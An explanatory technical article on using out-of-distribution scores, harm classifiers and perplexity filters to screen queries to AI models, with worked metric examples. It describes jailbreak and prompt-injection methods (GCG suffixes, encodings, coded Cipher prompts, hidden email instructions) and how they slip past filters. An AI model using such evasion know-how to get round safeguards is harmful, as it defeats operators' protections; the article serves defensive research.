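# Out-of-distribution detection as a defence against malicious inputs to AI models

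## Query screening and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods recognise inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. Most of them come from image recognition, where the usual worry is a mistake that involves no attacker, such as a model trained on photographs of road traffic giving a confident wrong answer when it receives a picture of something else. The methods are also useful for security, because an input unlike those a model normally receives may come from an attacker. An operator who notices such an input can block it or examine it more closely.

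Query screening means checking an input to a model, before or while the model answers, to decide whether to serve, block or review it. OOD detection is one way to do this, but it usually supplements a more common tool, a classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless queries.

### The path of a query

When a student asks a chatbot how nerve toxins act on the body, a separate program can read and score the query before the model responds. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes checks that run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

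If the input check flags nothing, the model starts to answer and an output check examines what it produces. For its image generator, OpenAI checks the input text and images and can stop generation at that stage. It then checks the finished image before the user sees it. An output check on text can run while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a check at Anthropic that reads the answer in batches during generation. The check also reads the user's question, because some answers look harmless without it.

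An operator can respond to a high score without refusing the query. When Anthropic blocks a request to one of its Fable models, it often re-runs the request on a less capable model and tells the user. A toxicology question like the student's may well be handled this way. The operator can also send the query to a stronger check. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. A flag at the first stage only used some extra computing time, so the operator could flag freely there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds for the same purpose, and runs the more compute-intensive second model only on queries whose first score falls between them.

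Finally, the operator can serve the query and log it for review. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists detecting and disrupting threats offline as a layer behind the model's own refusals and the live classifiers, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts that it considers higher risk. Both companies call their live checks classifiers. An OOD detector can be used at any of the same points, since it also produces a score that the operator can use to trigger any of these actions.

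### What makes an input malicious

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors against twelve families of jailbreak, including machine-optimised strings of characters at the end of a request, translations into Zulu, requests broken into parts, and persuasive paraphrases in ordinary prose.

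Image classifiers face a different kind of attack, the adversarial example, in which the attacker alters an input slightly to cause an error. In the standard definition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), an adversarial example for a classifier f and an image x is an image x′ = x + δ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), where the size of δ stays below a small limit ε. The two images look the same to a person.

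*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses the term "model extraction" for attacks that recover details of a model's architecture or parameters. The term also covers copying a model's behaviour by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. Some extraction queries can be recognised individually. For example, Anthropic blocks outright prompts that ask the model to repeat its reasoning verbatim, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Others are legitimate questions on their own, and their purpose can be recognised only from the whole collection.

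### Classifier, detector and threshold

A harm classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, then estimates how likely a query is to be harmful. Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this estimate tends to get worse on prompts from sources absent from the training data.

A basic OOD detector learns only from a reference set, which is a collection of inputs that the service should accept. It gives each new input an OOD score, which rises as the input becomes less like that set. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built such a detector from about 40,000 safe prompts, and no harmful ones, drawn from three public collections of instructions. Because this training doesn't cover harm as such, a request for malware and a harmless request in an unfamiliar dialect can receive the same score.

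The detector becomes a decision rule once the operator adds a threshold t:

flag x if s(x) > t

Here s(x) is the OOD score of the input x. To set the threshold t, the operator chooses the share α of harmless traffic that the service can tolerate flagging, then takes the 1 − α quantile of the reference set's scores. With α = 0.01, t is the 99th percentile. The inputs used to set the threshold should be separate from those used to build the score, because an input is always close to itself. Ganguly and colleagues split their reference set in half to avoid this kind of bias when comparing prompts with their nearest neighbours.

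With a 99th-percentile threshold, a service that receives a million harmless queries a day will flag about 10,000 of them. If each flag means a refusal, this will annoy many users. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated some of their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that rate, the service would refuse 1,000 of the million queries.

These figures hold only if the traffic resembles the inputs used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's internal representation in the model with those of known harmless and harmful prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the prompts in one real-user collection, depending on which of four language models it protected. At those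 rates, a system planned for 50,000 false alarms per million queries would produce at least 116,000. The size of the calibration set also matters. The experiment's curated set held 200 prompts, so a 99th-percentile threshold drawn from it would depend on the two or three highest scores.

### Measuring a detector

The true positive rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. In an invented test set of 20 malicious and 100 harmless queries, a detector ranks the queries as follows.

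| Rank by OOD score, highest first | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 12 | 0 |
| 13–20 | 0 | 8 |
| 21–27 | 7 | 0 |
| 28–49 | 0 | 22 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |
| 51–120 | 0 | 70 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the whole ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 malicious and 100 harmless queries, which form 2,000 pairs. The top twelve malicious queries outrank all 100 harmless ones, the next seven outrank 92, and the last outranks 70, so 1,914 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1,914 / 2,000 = 0.957.

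FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of malicious inputs. To catch 19 of the 20 malicious queries, the detector must also flag the eight harmless queries, out of 100, that rank above the nineteenth malicious one, so FPR@95 is 8%. If an operator can accept a false positive rate of only 1%, the same detector catches the top twelve malicious queries and misses the other eight, a true positive rate of 60%.

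Real results show the same gap. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports a method for recognising harmful prompts from a model's internal activity. Across twelve models, it averaged an AUROC of 0.962 and a true positive rate of 60.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Another method in the paper had an AUROC of 0.982, only two points higher, but caught about 80% of harmful prompts at the same false positive rate. AUROC gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use, and by itself it is a poor measure of performance at strict ones.

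FPR@95 can also mislead because its value depends on which class counts as positive. Much of the OOD literature treats in-distribution inputs as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) both define the measure this way. A "true positive" is then an ordinary input that the detector accepts, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs it accepts when it accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. In the example, accepting 95 of the 100 harmless queries puts the threshold somewhere among ranks 13 to 20. Eight of the 20 malicious queries then pass, so FPR@95 is 40%, compared with 8% under the other convention for the same detector and data.

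*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that OOD papers cite one another but differ, without acknowledgement, in which class they count as positive. Ganguly and colleagues count harmful prompts as positive, which is the more natural choice for query screening, but their FPR@95 may not measure the same quantity as an FPR@95 from image recognition. AUROC is the same under both conventions, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

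### Origins of the idea

Computer security faced the choice between the two approaches decades earlier. A signature-based intrusion detection system compares activity on a computer or network with stored patterns of known attacks, so it can recognise only those attacks. An anomaly-based system builds a profile of normal activity and flags departures from it. Denning (1987) proposed an influential anomaly-based model, based on the hypothesis that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use in a system's audit records. The model kept statistical profiles of behaviour and did not depend on any particular type of intrusion. High false-alarm rates and missed attacks that resemble normal activity have been persistent weaknesses of anomaly-based systems, and OOD detectors for AI models share both.

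In machine learning, the corresponding problem is called one-class classification, a term from the 1990s for learning a category only from examples of that category. Engineers used it to monitor helicopter gearboxes and nuclear plants, for which there are many records of normal operation but few of disaster. Current detectors still use the older techniques. For example, the last step in one version of the detector in *Trust The Typical* is a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around the accepted examples.

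The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" itself comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Their method needs nothing beyond an ordinary trained classifier. The last step of such a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores into a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as a sign that the input was familiar. As an OOD score it becomes

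s(x) = 1 − maxₖ p(y = k | x)

where p(y = k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k.

It was not obvious that this would work, because neural networks are often confident about meaningless inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, and the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. For a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, the AUROC was 0.95 against pictures of scenes. The score worked less well when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and only 0.61 against blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

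### Unusual, mishandled and malicious inputs

An input can be unusual, the model can handle it badly, and its sender can mean harm. Any of these can occur without the others, but discussions of OOD detection often conflate them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting a classifier's errors and recognising inputs from another distribution as separate problems, although they used the same score for both. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that later scores are also used for both. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) explains where the two problems differ. A model may generalise well enough to classify an unfamiliar input correctly, and a good OOD detector will then reject a valid input. The model may also misclassify an input similar to its training data, and the detector will miss the error.

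Many detectors measure unfamiliarity only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that detectors built on a classifier's features or confidence test whether an input produces atypical features or an uncertain prediction. An input from an entirely different source can produce ordinary features if the classifier never learned the features that would distinguish it.

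In their glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define out-of-distribution data as data collected at a different time or under different conditions from the training data, and a jailbreak as an attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. Only the second definition refers to intent, and neither implies the other. Ganguly and colleagues overstate the connection when they write that adversarial prompts, including jailbreaks, are out-of-distribution "by definition" because they must deviate from natural language to work. A persuasive paraphrase is natural language, and Karunanayake and colleagues place adversarial images closer to the training data than changes of style or subject on their scale of distribution shifts.

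A good detector may still identify many attacks as unusual, but this needs to be tested for each kind of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found that results differed widely between families of jailbreak. In some cases, a detector ranked a family well above harmless prompts on average but still caught few of its members at a strict threshold.

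## What an out-of-distribution score adds to a harm classifier

A harm classifier works best on queries that resemble its training examples. An attacker can often make a query unlike those examples without changing the underlying request, for instance by encoding it or hiding it in code. An OOD score may help because it can flag an unfamiliar input even if nobody has labelled a similar one.

### How classifiers cope with unfamiliar attacks

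Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested LlamaGuard-8B, a harm classifier from Meta, on 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts. They also tested it on the same prompts disguised in three ways: with a template of innocent-looking instructions, as program code, and in a text encoding. LlamaGuard blocked 72 of the plain prompts, 50 in the template, 20 in code and 12 in the encoding. The underlying requests were identical, so the drop must come from their form. The experiment used only one attack of each kind, and other templates or encodings could give quite different figures.

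Fomin found a similar gap. LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Fomin also trained a classifier on a language model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes internally. It had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary tests, but only 0.912 when Fomin held each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise datasets. Eleven of the 17 contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source often reveals its label, and a separate classifier identified the source correctly 96.6% of the time.

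The size of the gap depends on the classifier and the attack. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark of 18 defences, found that performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak. For a later version with 15 defences, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers and held out some datasets for testing. The best of these classifiers, based on the small language model DeBERTa, caught 96.3% of attacks from familiar datasets and 91.0% from the held-out ones. The detection rate of a simpler classifier that used only individual words fell from 61.8% to 39.6%. Unfamiliar data also caused more false alarms. DeBERTa's published precision and recall imply that its false positive rate rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

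In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on three types of attack absent from its training data. At its default threshold, it caught all 60 prompts with noisy suffixes and all 100 encoded prompts, but none of the 60 that hid a request inside a harmless-looking structure. It caught the encoded prompts largely because a preprocessing step, which the developers had written for this kind of attack, decoded the text first. Without that step, it caught 7% of them.

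Lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03 caught all 60 missed prompts and flagged none of 2,000 harmless ones. This suggests the classifier had scored the attacks above the harmless prompts and only the threshold was wrong. But Ahmed and colleagues chose the new threshold by testing it on the same attacks. Their figures are also inconsistent, because they report that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, and a threshold of 0.03 would miss those.

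### The best possible test

Suppose an operator knew how often each possible query x occurs in harmless traffic, p_safe(x), and among attacks, p_harm(x). A statistical result from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the best test for telling the two apart:

flag x if p_harm(x) / p_safe(x) > λ

The operator chooses λ to set the false positive rate. No other test with the same false positive rate catches more attacks. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) applies this test to OOD detection for text, to catch unfamiliar inputs instead of attacks.

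In practice, the operator can sample harmless traffic but knows much less about future attacks. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes more generally that the distribution of unfamiliar inputs is hard to obtain. A harm classifier in effect estimates the ratio from examples of past attacks. A basic OOD detector estimates only p_safe and flags queries for which it is low, which amounts to assuming that p_harm is the same for every query. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that this score ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier would if it were trained to tell accepted inputs from uniform random noise. The detector is therefore like a harm classifier trained on random noise instead of harmful examples.

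An invented service with three types of query shows when this works.

| Query type | Share of safe traffic | Share of attacks | p_harm / p_safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Uncommon | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.70 | 70 |

If the operator flags only the rare type, the service catches 70% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Flagging the uncommon type as well raises these figures to 80% and 10%. The OOD detector does as well as the best possible test in this example because the rarest type in safe traffic also has the highest ratio. As *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains, ranking inputs by their rarity under p_safe is optimal whenever it gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio. A uniform p_harm guarantees this but isn't required. Without one, whether the orders match depends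 on which inputs attackers choose.

If attackers copy the mix of types in safe queries (0.90, 0.09 and 0.01), the ratio is 1 for every type. Flagging the rare type then catches 1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, which is no better than flagging queries at random. If all attackers use the common type, flagging the rare type catches no attacks.

Real detectors can do worse than chance too. The benchmark by Zizzo and colleagues included a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. On the datasets kept back for testing, the filter caught 0.3% of attacks, while its published accuracy implies that it flagged about 15% of harmless prompts. The attacks included many role-play jailbreaks, which can be long but fluent.

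Lin and Gu give a mathematical example of the same failure. Harmless inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, while the inputs to catch have mean 0 and variance 0.01, so they cluster near the centre. The ratio of the second density to the first is 10 at the centre and practically zero at a distance of 1. A detector that uses only the density of harmless inputs rates the centre as safest, even though the ratio is highest there.

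The result also depends on how the detector represents its inputs. Suppose a new detector divides the common type in the table into 100 equally frequent subtypes. Each now makes up 0.009 of safe traffic, less than the rare type's 0.01, so the detector flags the most ordinary queries first, even though the traffic hasn't changed. The ratio is still 0.22 for every subtype, because the division shrinks both shares equally. The choice of embedding, the vector that represents a text, can affect an OOD detector similarly, because it determines which queries lie in crowded regions and which look isolated.

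Lin and Gu tried to improve on the uniform assumption by using Wikipedia text as a stand-in for unfamiliar inputs. Their score is a query's distance from the accepted examples minus half its distance from the Wikipedia text. Across four collections of requests to virtual assistants and similar systems, its average FPR@95 was 14.9%, compared with 17.4% for the plain distance score. The test inputs were unfamiliar kinds of requests and involved no attackers. An operator could replace Wikipedia with known attacks, but the detector would then be a kind of harm classifier and, like other harm classifiers, would depend on past examples.

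OOD scores could still help a harm classifier in three ways. They may detect attacks without examples of them, flag inputs the classifier is likely to misclassify, or help identify new kinds of attack. Each use depends on different assumptions.

### Detection without attack examples

Ganguly and colleagues argue that defenders who rely on classifiers will always lag behind attackers, because an attacker needs only one style of prompt that the classifier has not seen, while the defender must keep collecting examples of harm. A description of safe use should need less updating, and it does not depend on the form of the next attack.

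An out-of-distribution score helps a harm classifier only if attacks fall where harmless queries are rare. The reference set must also cover the harmless traffic well and contain no attacks. An operator who builds the set from the service's own past traffic will probably include some unnoticed attacks, and the detector will treat similar ones as normal.

Without examples of attacks, developers also can't know which differences between inputs a detector should measure. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that, for image classifiers, restricting a distance score to the features that worked best against a particular set of unfamiliar images raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one set of images could make detection worse on another. Some knowledge of an attack would therefore improve detection a great deal,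 though the improvement may not carry over to the next attack.

An operator can set the threshold from harmless queries alone, but needs attacks to measure how many the detector catches. Ganguly and colleagues drew their harmless test prompts from the same instruction collections as the reference set, and their harmful ones from other sources, including collections of hate speech. Fomin's results suggest that a detector could separate these partly by style or source. Harmless and harmful prompts from the same users would make a harder and more informative test. AdaptiveGuard's training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts as examples of unusual input, so its results are not evidence for detection without attack examples.

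### Warning that the classifier may be wrong

A classifier's own confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes when it is a harm classifier built on a language model, according to Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Several of the models they tested gave most of their predictions a confidence of at least 90%. On jailbreak prompts, even the most accurate model, WildGuard, had an average gap of 34.9 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy.

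A harm classifier gives an estimate, often a confident one, even for inputs unlike any of the harmful or harmless examples it was trained on. It has no basis for that estimate, and an OOD score could supply a separate warning.

To find inputs that a harm classifier may misjudge, the operator should compare each query with all of the classifier's training data, including the harmful examples. A detector meant to catch attacks compares queries with accepted inputs, so it would give a high score to a blunt request for malware, even though the classifier was probably trained on many similar requests and will judge it correctly. AdaptiveGuard's detector makes the broader comparison, measuring a prompt's distance from both the safe and the unsafe training prompts.

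The warning is useful only if the classifier's mistakes fall mainly on unfamiliar queries. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even in theory, one score cannot in general be best at finding both unfamiliar inputs and mistakes. The best score for unfamiliar inputs is again a likelihood ratio, which depends only on how often the input occurs in each of the two distributions. The best score for mistakes is the classifier's expected loss on the input, which also depends on what the classifier predicts and how ambiguous the correct answer is.

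*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared confidence and distance as ways to detect an image classifier's errors, of which there were 708 on 10,000 ordinary test images. The classifier's confidence separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.822 for distance from typical examples of the predicted class. Adding the distance to two confidence measures lowered their combined AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881.

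Distance might do better on jailbreaks, where a query's unfamiliar form can itself cause the mistake. Gogulapati tested only familiar images, a single classifier and a deliberately simple distance measure. Still, the experiment gives operators reason to be careful about blending an OOD score into a classifier's confidence, since this can make errors on ordinary traffic harder to find.

### Finding new kinds of attack

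An OOD detector can also flag attacks that nobody has described yet. Staff can review the flagged queries, label the attacks and add them to the classifier's training data. For this use, the detector has to flag few enough queries for people to check, but it doesn't have to be accurate enough to refuse queries by itself.

In the three-type example, suppose one query in a thousand is an attack, so a million queries contain 1,000 attacks. Flagging the rare type catches 700 of them and 9,990 harmless queries, so reviewers must read about 15 flagged queries for every attack they find. This may be manageable, especially if many of the attacks look alike and reviewers can examine them in groups. But a new attack that appears only ten times would add about seven queries to a list of more than 10,000, and reviewers could easily miss it.

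The list also omits attacks that look ordinary to the detector. An operator who sees few new attacks there can't tell whether attackers have stopped inventing them or have found ones the detector misses. The retraining experiments by Yang and colleagues don't address this problem, because they used 992 jailbreak prompts that the detector had already flagged correctly. They measure how quickly a classifier learns from an attack after it is discovered. A live service would also flag harmless queries, and if the operator labelled these as attacks, retraining would teach the classifier to block unusual but legitimate requests.

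## Scores from a language model's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text before it. Text unlike the model's training data tends to get low probabilities, so these probabilities can serve as an OOD score, with the training data as the reference distribution. The operator can compute the score without a collection of accepted queries, but needs one to choose a sensible threshold.

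### Perplexity

The usual score of this kind is perplexity. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the earlier ones. If a model considered 25 tokens equally likely at every step, and the text always used one of them, the perplexity would be 25. Some invented probabilities for the question "How do magnets work" show the calculation.

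| Token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|
| How | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| do | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| magnets | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| work | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last column averages 3.22, so the perplexity is exp(3.22), or about 25. Replacing "work" with a punctuation token that has a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity to about 669. In a 100-token text with a perplexity of 25, the same replacement would raise it only to about 28. Scores therefore vary much more for short texts than for long ones.

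### From score to filter

A perplexity filter runs each prompt through a language model, which can be the protected model itself or a small one such as GPT-2. It calculates the prompt's perplexity from the average log probability of its tokens and blocks the prompt if the perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Averaging over the whole prompt can hide an attack. Suppose an attacker adds 20 tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 0.0001, to a request of 80 tokens that each have a probability of 0.1. The gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000 on its own, but the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 40. A windowed filter would find the gibberish because it scores each stretch of 10 or 20 tokens separately and uses the highest result. But it can also block a long, harmless prompt because of a single odd stretch.

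### The filters of 2023

Researchers began testing these filters on jailbreaks after an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) was published in 2023. GCG adds filler tokens to the end of a harmful request, then repeatedly swaps them, using the model's gradients to find swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters, one for whole prompts and one for ten-token windows, on five open models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Those requests all passed, as intended, because the filters were meant to catch only the attack suffixes. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model, and no attacks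 passed in any other case.

The whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues considered this too high to justify refusing flagged prompts and suggested sending them to other defences. They set their thresholds using only harmful requests, so nothing in the procedure limited false alarms. Setting the thresholds on harmless traffic would have limited them, but might have missed some attacks.

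In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 GCG prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than attacks. Many of these ordinary prompts were single words or short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

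A GCG prompt is never that short, because it contains a complete request and a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. On test data it scored 94.2% on F2, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught and gives more weight to the latter. The best threshold on perplexity alone scored 87.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG prompts but none of 23 jailbreaks written by people. Its drawback is that it learned from labelled attacks, which makes it a small harm classifier that uses an OOD score as one of its inputs.

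*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates individual tokens rather than windows of tokens. This could let an operator see which part of a prompt caused the alarm.

### Later tests and a product

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google tested a perplexity filter against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read. The material was an email meant to make the model send the user's passport number to the attacker. One attack, a beam search, produced strings of unrelated words. The filter caught 75% of these emails on Gemini 1.5 Flash without flagging any harmless emails, and 68% on Gemini 1.5 Pro at a false positive rate of 1%. Of the window sizes compared, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% with no false positives and 90.5%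 at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

These false positive rates are much lower than those of Jain and colleagues, probably in part because Google set its thresholds using harmless emails. The filter performed poorly against an attack that produced readable instructions, as perplexity filters generally do against fluent attacks.

NVIDIA includes perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, its library for adding safety checks to language-model applications. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, one check scores the beginning and end of any prompt longer than 20 words and blocks the prompt if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. The minimum length exempts the short prompts that caused many false alarms for Alon and Kamfonas. NVIDIA reports that the check catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks and flags 0.04% of harmless prompts. However, the threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those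 same 50 attacks, so a figure close to 49 was guaranteed, and the check could catch a larger or smaller share of new GCG attacks.

The library's other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is above 89.79. This is almost the reverse of an ordinary perplexity filter, because long, predictable text gets the highest scores. The check can catch some of the long, fluent jailbreaks that the first check misses, but it detected only 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts. Many of the false alarms were prompts that resembled system instructions. NVIDIA warns that both checks will flag far more harmless text when the input is code or isn't in English.

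NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for the library, presents the checks as a lightweight alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe. In the tutorial, they block a GCG-style prompt before the application calls its main model. The checks take 115 milliseconds on average with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one.

### Why a probable input can still be foreign

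A perplexity filter treats predictable text as normal. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, tested such a filter on Cipher, a jailbreak that uses coded messages. The filter's AUROC was below 0.03 in all six tests, meaning that it nearly always rated harmless prompts as more suspicious than the attacks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the fixed format of Cipher prompts, which makes them easy to predict.

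The same thing can happen with images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to their training photographs. One model, Glow, averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new photographs of animals and vehicles and 2.39 on house numbers, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image. Two other types of model also gave house numbers higher likelihoods. The error didn't occur in reverse, because a Glow model trained on house numbers gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to animals and vehicles.

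The most probable input can be a strange one, as a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a chance of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13% chance. Seeing 100 heads would therefore be good reason to suspect a different coin, yet a filter that flags only improbable sequences would rate that sequence as the most normal.

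As with the division of common queries into subtypes, a change of representation can also change which continuous inputs, such as embeddings, look unusual. If z = f(x) is another way of writing the same input x, and f is reversible, the densities are related by

p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |∂f/∂x|

The last factor measures how much f stretches the space around x. Suppose a feature x lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so that values near 1 look most normal. If a developer records the feature as z = x³ instead, the density becomes 2/(3x), and values near 1 look least normal. Both densities are correct, and the change loses no information.

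Glow calculates likelihoods with this formula, and the stretching factor was the main source of the high values for house numbers. But Nalisnick and colleagues found the same paradox in a version where the factor was the same for all images, so it can't be the whole explanation. Perplexity has no such factor, because tokens have probabilities, not densities, but it still has the problem shown by the coin example.

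### Typicality and likelihood ratios

One repair is to flag inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, do this for a batch of M inputs with the score

s(x₁, …, x_M) = | −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H |

Here H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. For the coin, −log p averages 0.325 per toss, and a sequence of 100 tosses with ten tails has exactly this value. The run of 100 heads has a value of 0.105, so it stands out from typical sequences. To set the threshold, Nalisnick and colleagues repeatedly draw batches of M inputs from held-out normal data and take a high quantile of the batch scores.

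When Glow was trained on the animal and vehicle photographs, the test flagged every batch of ten house numbers and 1% of normal batches. With batches of two, it flagged only 42% of the house numbers. This is a serious limitation for query screening, because operators usually have to judge one query at a time. For text, a two-sided perplexity filter should catch both Cipher prompts and GCG suffixes, at least on data like that of Chen and colleagues, but it would miss an attack with average perplexity.

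Larger batches don't help if foreign inputs have the same likelihoods as normal ones. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained another type of model on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of pictures of letters, even with 25 pictures in each. *Trust The Typical* applies typicality to embeddings of prompts instead of their likelihoods.

Another repair compares two models. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that a likelihood mixes features specific to the training data with general background, such as the black area around an object. In their pictures of clothing and digits, the proportion of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the likelihood. They remove this influence with a background model p₀, which they train on the same data after randomly changing some of the pixels or letters, often 10% to 20% of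 them. As an OOD score, the comparison is

s(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

The score is low if the main model p predicts the input much better than the background model does. Features that both models predict equally well cancel out. The stretching factor in the earlier formula cancels too, because it multiplies both densities equally, so this score doesn't depend on the representation in the same way.

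For a model trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994. For one trained on animals and vehicles and tested on house numbers, it rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The improvement was smaller, from 0.626 to 0.755, in a more realistic test on DNA fragments from bacteria discovered after those in the training data. The method had some help from examples of other unfamiliar inputs, which Ren and colleagues used to tune the background model.

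An operator could apply the ratio to queries by comparing the probabilities from a language model trained on the service's accepted traffic with those from a general model. Harmless code has a high perplexity under many models, but a model trained on a programming service's queries should predict it better than the general model. This might prevent some of the false alarms caused by a filter that uses perplexity alone. However, the operator would have to run two models, and the image and DNA results are weak evidence of how well this would work on jailbreaks.

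### Confidence in the first token

An operator can also look at the probabilities that the protected model gives to its own answer. Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), by Chen and colleagues, uses the model's confidence in the first token of its response. This is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability, applied to tokens instead of image classes. The idea is that a jailbreak may lower this confidence, either because it creates a conflict between following instructions and refusing or because the model's safety training didn't cover that kind of input.

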